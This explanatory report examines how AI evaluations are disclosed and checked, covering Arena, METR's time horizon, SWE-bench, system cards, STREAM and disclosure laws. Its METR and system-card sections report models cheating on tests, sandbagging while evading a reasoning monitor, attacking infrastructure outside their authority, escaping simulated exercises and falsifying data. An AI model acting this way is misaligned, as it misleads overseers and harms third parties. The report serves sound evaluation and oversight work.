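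Arena points out that a language model judged this experiment, so the relative gain of 112% does not apply to the leaderboard itself. The researchers anticipated this objection and reported that rankings on these 500 questions correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena's kind of question, but it does not show how many points a developer would gain from human voters.

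### The operators' reply and the new rules

The operators first answered that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed that this reply did not address developers who test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. In a fuller response, the operators denied giving large companies special treatment. They said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants while capacity lasted, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025.

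They also disputed the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The operators agreed to state that every developer may test several variants, and to identify the models they had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. This matters because a retired model's score reflects the questions people asked while it was active, and the mix has changed. English, for example, fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% in under two years. Arena now publishes a list of models it has retired from voting.

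The operators also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under a broader rule introduced in September 2025, they label the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as "preliminary" until there are enough new votes, but the rule doesn't specify how many. New votes reduce the inflation because they played no part in choosing the variant. If the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an inflation of 11 points to between 6 and 7.

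Other changes deal with the Llama 4 problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

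Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any variant they choose, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The rules do not require anyone to publish the number of variants. Arena still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

The leaderboard has become a large business. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and it has since reported annualised revenue of $100 million. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including some whose models it ranks. There is no evidence that payment affects a model's score. Outsiders can partly check this by running the public code on the votes Arena releases, but they cannot check how many private tests a paying customer ran before choosing a model to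 release.

Arena has also begun to measure more than preferences. In June 2026, it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. The leaderboard uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index" based on failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures could detect faults that voters miss when an answer is pleasant, though some of them depend on another model's judgement. Arena revised two of the agent measures in September and October 2026, after finding that they did not reward models for making fewer mistakes in the first place.

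## METR's time-horizon measure: what publishing a method lets others check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses more about its best-known measure, the time horizon, than Arena does about its leaderboard. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR publishes the analysis code, the results and detailed accounts of its own mistakes, so outsiders can see how much the results depend on its choices of method.

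### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person affects less than an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
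2. A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the formula is

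P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of *β*. The chance is *p* at a length of *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, and a 26% chance of completing one that takes eight hours.

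The hours measure how long tasks take people. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a model the same kind of job every day may therefore find it much more or much less reliable than its horizon suggests. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors warned on METR's website (METR, 2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

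### New tasks and a corrected curve

In the same month, METR (2026) updated its original suite of 170 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the estimated time for the horizon to double, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably represent a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

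METR also switched harnesses at the same time, and tested the effect by running five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old harness to 6.0 in the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are within the margins of error, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks.

The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The upper end of a leading model's horizon therefore depends largely on these estimates.

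On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its modelling assumptions that the software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, making the model's horizon too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

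Anyone with the published code and data can repeat this calculation without access to the models and try other curves. Gus Hamilton, for example, fitted a curve from survival statistics, which treats a failed task like a death. METR compared this curve with several others and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

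METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is sensitive to a few failures on short tasks. When a METR analyst changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Those failures had flattened the curve, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

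### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

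| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How to count cheating attempts depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that copies the expected answer, so for them a cheating attempt is a failure. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, understates its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes mainly measures how well the model can get a pass, honestly or not.

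METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

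If METR had published only the figure from its standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like an ordinary model with a horizon close to Opus 4.6's. Because METR reported all three figures, readers could see that the test had stopped working well for this model. They still have to trust METR's detection of cheating, which combines automatic searches with human review, because they cannot tell from a list of passes and failures whether the reviewers missed any cheating.

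### Longer tasks

By the time of that report, the suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) had already called it "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 hours comes from extending the curve beyond METR's data.

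METR has since relied more on small numbers of difficult tests. In April, it presented early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents completed programming tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, among them a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show what a model is capable of, but they are too few to fit a reliable curve.

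On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Both of these accounts are second-hand, so the figures need some caution.

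The models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The older suite consisted almost entirely of tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that works, but a program cannot easily check whether an evaluation is worth running.

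### Criticisms of the measure

Many critics object to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the measure's authors conceded that the method uses data inefficiently. The team had wanted a measure that people could interpret, and had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable margins of error.

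The human timings are another source of error. In its March analysis, METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks that appear longest are especially likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that the best of many Arena scores tends to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

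Errors of this size make it hard to rank two current models, but they matter much less for the long-term trend. The earliest version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours is roughly a 200-fold increase in three years. If its true horizon were only 5 hours, the increase would still be more than 80-fold.

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that a horizon may add little to the percentage of tasks solved. This is partly true, since a model that solves more of the suite will usually have a longer horizon. The horizon mainly adds a unit that people understand, hours of human work, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human task times.

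Another common objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for practical use. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts without a failure. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar path, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

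That is a reasonable answer for someone forecasting progress, but it doesn't help a user who needs reliability now. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure isn't reliable, because the curve fits poorly for short tasks, but it shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right almost every time.

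### Repeating the calculation and predicting real work

An outsider who runs METR's code and gets the same 12-hour time horizon has confirmed only the calculation. Testing whether the horizon predicts success in a workplace requires comparing it with results from that workplace.

METR acknowledges several reasons to expect its results to differ from performance in real jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Its paid testers knew little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee might finish the same work much faster. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

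OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the missing workplace data. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours for the agents' work at OpenAI, far below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

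In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents are 80% successful on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, but he extrapolated these from a general index of AI capabilities, and METR did not measure them directly. He also reports an estimate that an expert in a particular area may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference would account for much of the gap but leave a factor of three or four.

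The evidence on the rate of progress is mixed. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which suggests the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The time horizon seems to show fairly well whether agents are improving at software work that a program can check, but it predicts poorly whether a particular job will succeed. A company deciding whether to delegate that job would learn more from a trial on its own work.

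### Two benchmarks whose scores changed meaning

Checks of other benchmarks have changed how their published scores should be interpreted. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests for the solutions, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed one of these problems might therefore have solved it correctly.

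OpenAI deliberately picked problems that gave models trouble, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, enough to make small differences between high scores meaningless. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A very high score could therefore be a bad sign, because a model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good solution.

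The meaning of an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness. The benchmark consists of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

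Both scores are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair basis for comparing models because every model uses the same standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with software designed for it, so that result is relevant only to people who will use it with similar software. Under the first of the five conditions, the system that earned the record was the model together with its harness. Anyone who saw only the higher score might credit the model with a 37-point gain that came from the software around it.

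### The cost of openness

OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public, but publication also let them enter training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, including benchmark questions and their solutions. A model trained on an answer can reproduce it without having the ability the question is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

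METR limits the risk by withholding most of its tasks. It has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228, about 15%, and asked developers not to train on them. It also requires companies that host open models for its tests to keep none of the data, since running a private task on another company's computers reveals the task to that company.

METR uses both public and private tasks, so it can check for contamination by recalculating horizons from the private tasks alone. For most models, the 50% horizon changes by only 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it drops by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on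 similar tasks elsewhere, so METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than contamination. That explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on Anthropic's word.

Developers can still prepare a model for METR's tasks when the questions are withheld. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to influence the result. The higher score reflects a real improvement if the training makes the model better at such work in general, but the horizon will overstate the model's ability if the training helps only with the narrow topics in the suite.

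Most of METR's tasks are private, which also makes their faults harder for outsiders to find. In January 2026, METR removed or revised 68 of its 170 original tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Outsiders could not have found most of these faults. They can still use the published method, code and results for each task to check the statistics and test how much a few tasks affect the horizon. To have the tasks checked as well, METR could let independent reviewers inspect them in confidence, or publish tasks it no longer uses. Confidential review would keep the tasks out of training data, but the public would have to trust the reviewers. Publishing retired tasks would let anyone look for faults, but only after the scores had influenced people's decisions.

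## System cards: what developers disclose about their tests

METR tests only some models and some of their abilities. For most other safety results, the public depends on a report, called a system card, that the developer publishes with the model. System cards descend from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document stating what a model was for and how well it performed, including for different groups of people. Today's system cards are much longer and also cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how often a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than fifty charts.

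Even a long report can omit what a reader needs to judge a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that many reports give too little detail about how developers ran their tests, what the results were, and how those results led to a decision. They propose STREAM, a checklist they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. It resembles the CONSORT guidelines, which set out what doctors should include when they report a clinical trial.

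### The STREAM criteria

The first version of STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has six groups of criteria, and most of the criteria would also suit tests of other subjects.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm or rule it out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who set the grading criteria, and how reliable the graders are |
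| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and what the testers did to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or another comparison if a human one is not feasible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

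The elicitation criteria matter because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards blocked the answers, or that the testers did not try very hard. The time criterion addresses commercial pressure, since staff often test a model shortly before a planned release.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and says that developers already share many details privately with such institutes. It argues that if developers published more, a wider range of experts could suggest improvements to the tests.

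STREAM grades the report and not the test. A developer could describe a poor test in full and satisfy every criterion.

### A dangerous-capability result

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company assumes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, and it uses four tests of that skill. One consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Virologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time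 in 1,024.

Astra scored 55.78%. The 36 virologists who had taken the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Only about eight of the 36 scored that high, so the threshold is based on few people's scores, but Astra scored so far above it that a somewhat different group would not have changed the result.

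So far the card does well against the checklist, though its description of the test has no example question. It does not state the number of attempts, but a reader can partly work this out from the decimals. No whole number of correct answers out of 322 gives 55.78%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. The card also gives a second score of 63.11%, and producing both figures would take at least five complete runs if every question counts equally. With 322 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way, which is again too small to matter here.

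The second score exists because Astra refused to answer some questions. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on the model's ability. This adjustment doesn't change the outcome on the virology questions, but it does on another of the four tests. On sixty questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI rated Astra "High" after it passed the threshold on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment, it would have passed on two. This is a cautious way to treat refusals, and readers can see its effect because OpenAI published both scores.

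SecureBio also ran its virology test on a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's safeguard software switched off. It reported a score of 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's own result gives about 60%, which agrees within the margin of error. Few results in a system card have such outside confirmation. An ordinary reader would need the questions, prompts and tools to repeat the test. About the prompts and tools, OpenAI says only that it tried a variety of methods, including different prompts and supporting software, "where relevant".

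The cybersecurity results show how much those choices can matter. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff gave Astra web access, up to 64 subordinate agents and many hours to work. Astra broke into the official release of a widely used browser and, in a separate test, took control of a hardened operating system. The targets also differed, so resources and time may not explain the whole difference. Even so, someone who had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra could not attack hardened systems without human help, the ability on which OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", depends.

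### Scores below a threshold

A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. OpenAI used four further tests to check whether Astra could help experts design a dangerous new pathogen. It ran them on both the ordinary model and a version trained not to refuse. No score reached the threshold set for its test, so the company did not rate Astra "Critical" in biology. In one test, the model predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking and the threshold was 0.6.

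OpenAI set that threshold provisionally on the advice of internal and outside experts, not on human results. For the other three, it surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it writes that setting a threshold for these tasks is difficult. Reasonable experts might have set the gene-therapy threshold at 0.5, which Astra would have passed. OpenAI can defend its choice, but "below the threshold" reflects a judgement about where danger begins as well as a measurement.

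Also, a low score shows a lack of ability only if the model was trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The company concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra did this on instruction, and nothing in the card suggests that it held back in the biology tests. But OpenAI has disclosed a weakness in the evidence for its own reassuring result, which a company writing only for publicity would leave out.

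### An alignment result

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, so the checklist applies to them less well, but a reader needs much the same facts. OpenAI built one of its tests after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking exercises. It took some of the hardest exercises from a collection of 869 and placed a second copy of the flag, the hidden string the model is meant to find, in nearby infrastructure that the model had no authority to attack. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise honestly 1.3% of the time.

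By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack rate when no attacks are observed depends on the number of attempts. The text gives neither that number nor the number of exercises, but the success rate of 1.3% suggests at least 75 attempts, because a single success in fewer attempts would give a higher percentage. Zero attacks in 75 attempts would leave an upper bound of about 4%. OpenAI also writes that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which suggests at least 400 attempts across all settings and an upper bound below 1%.

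Even that bound assumes independent attempts. The test had only two planted targets, so running it many more times would reveal little about how the model behaves in other situations. OpenAI makes a similar point in a passage added six days after publication, explaining that a rate of zero does not show Astra would respect every limit on its authority. It also says that Astra's training had penalised cheating on other tasks, although OpenAI had not built training exercises to imitate this test. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the result as 48% against 0% without these qualifications. The different figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may be an average over several levels of reasoning effort.

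The card also reports a much worse result on the same subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to slip malicious code into somebody else's software. With an explicit ban on using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI warns that Astra often suspected a simulation, and that it is unclear how far this affected its behaviour. Like the AISI runs without a ban, OpenAI's planted-flag test did not state the limit, but Astra made no attacks there. That result alone would have given too favourable an impression.

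Another outside group, Apollo Research, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considers such low rates weak evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra's output often included statements that it was being tested.

### What full counts allow

In its largest alignment test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue the work. A monitoring model flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI bases its claim of "roughly half as many" serious problems on these counts.

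The card gives the counts, so readers can calculate the uncertainty in the claimed reduction. If the marked cases are independent, the true reduction probably lies between 30 and 69%, so Astra almost certainly received fewer marks. It is harder to tell whether its behaviour improved to the same degree. According to the card, OpenAI judged these cases from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less there about its misbehaviour. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the monitor having less to read. OpenAI does not make this connection in its account of the result, but critics can make it because OpenAI published both facts.

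### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic often reaches its conclusions by comparing a new model with an earlier one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it has no new worrying tendencies. This approach avoids repeating work, and it is sound if the earlier judgement was. But readers who want the evidence have to go back to an earlier card, and any error in that card would carry over to the new conclusion. OpenAI's fixed thresholds avoid this problem, although some, such as those in biology, are based on little more than expert opinion.

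Anthropic also sells the same model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A test result for one configuration may be badly wrong for the other, which is why STREAM calls for reporting both the exact version and the active safeguards.

By 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial of whether its model makes people more capable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In Anthropic's trial on biological weapons, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such a trial is closer to the real danger than any set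 of questions. But with only eight to ten people in a group, it can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so a result of "no significant effect" would be weak reassurance.

Anthropic's most disputed disclosure is a change to its definition of dangerous biological capability, which the company described as a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, explains that the old definition covered a model that could significantly help people make new weapons. Under the new one, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind that only world-leading specialists have. He argues that this threshold is strictly harder to meet, and says that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its own safety policy. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's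 system card*, adds that a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

Anthropic may have good reasons for thinking that the new wording describes the danger better, but the critics are right that readers also need Opus 4.8's result under the old definition to compare it with earlier models. Similarly, METR reported GPT-5's horizon on both its old and its new tasks.

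### Corrections

Companies often correct their system cards, and some corrections change what a result means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test questions, so the model may have seen in training some of the public test questions behind the scores in the original chart. The company replaced those scores with scores on a separate set of questions that it had not used.

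Other changes affect the conditions of a test or the wording of a promise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic originally gave a limit of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for one test, then corrected this to no limit. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it had extended an earlier commitment to "all future models" above a certain capability, then restored the narrower original phrase, "all future frontier models". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions almost three weeks after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, to reduce confusion.

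Outsiders could not have discovered most of these errors, because only the company knew how it had trained the model or configured the test. The change logs are a good sign, since a company that records its mistakes in public is easier to believe about its other claims. They also show that the company may later withdraw figures that readers relied on in a card's first week.

### The Transparency Index

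The best-known attempt to score disclosure across the industry is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). It rated ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its 100 indicators cover more than system cards, including the materials that go into a model (such as training data), the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 37 out of 100. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports on the indicators, and 14 did.

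The average score rose to 58 that year and then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which concludes that the earlier progress has been lost. Part of the fall could come from harder questions, because the researchers had planned from the start to adjust the indicators between editions. The set of companies also changes, which makes the averages harder to compare.

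Companies usually disclose that they have tested a model's capabilities and risks. They disclose much less about their methods, the involvement of outsiders, whether anyone could reproduce the results, and how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Readers need these details to judge whether a score is good evidence. In Astra's card, OpenAI is unusually frank about overlap with the training data. It warns that the model's score of 100% on a set of exercises in exploiting known browser flaws may be inflated. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

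The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, all ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public rankings will probably end the worst secrecy without getting companies to publish reports that others can check in full.

The index measures disclosure because outsiders can check what a company has published, whereas scoring safety would require them to test every model themselves. The score therefore does not show whether a model is safe, since a company would score well for fully documenting a dangerous model and poorly for releasing a harmless one without documentation.

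### Choosing the tests, and the law on false statements

The main objection to system cards is that the developer chooses what to test, sets the threshold and writes the description. The evidence supports much of this objection. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a report on its release tests could not have warned anyone about the problem. Anthropic changed the definition it used to judge its own model. McCaslin and colleagues also point to other industries, where Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

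Defenders can reply that a company that publishes a claim can be contradicted. This happened in the argument over Opus 4.8, and AISI's findings in OpenAI's own card contradict the most favourable reading of Astra's results. But critics of Opus 4.8 had two public wordings to compare, and AISI had access to the model before release. When a result rests on private questions and an unreleased version, the public has nothing to contradict it with.

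Legislators have begun to attach penalties to false statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what they removed and why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

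The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, and the public may see only a summary. A company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. The European regulator therefore receives more information and can impose larger fines, while California's approach makes more information available to journalists and researchers.

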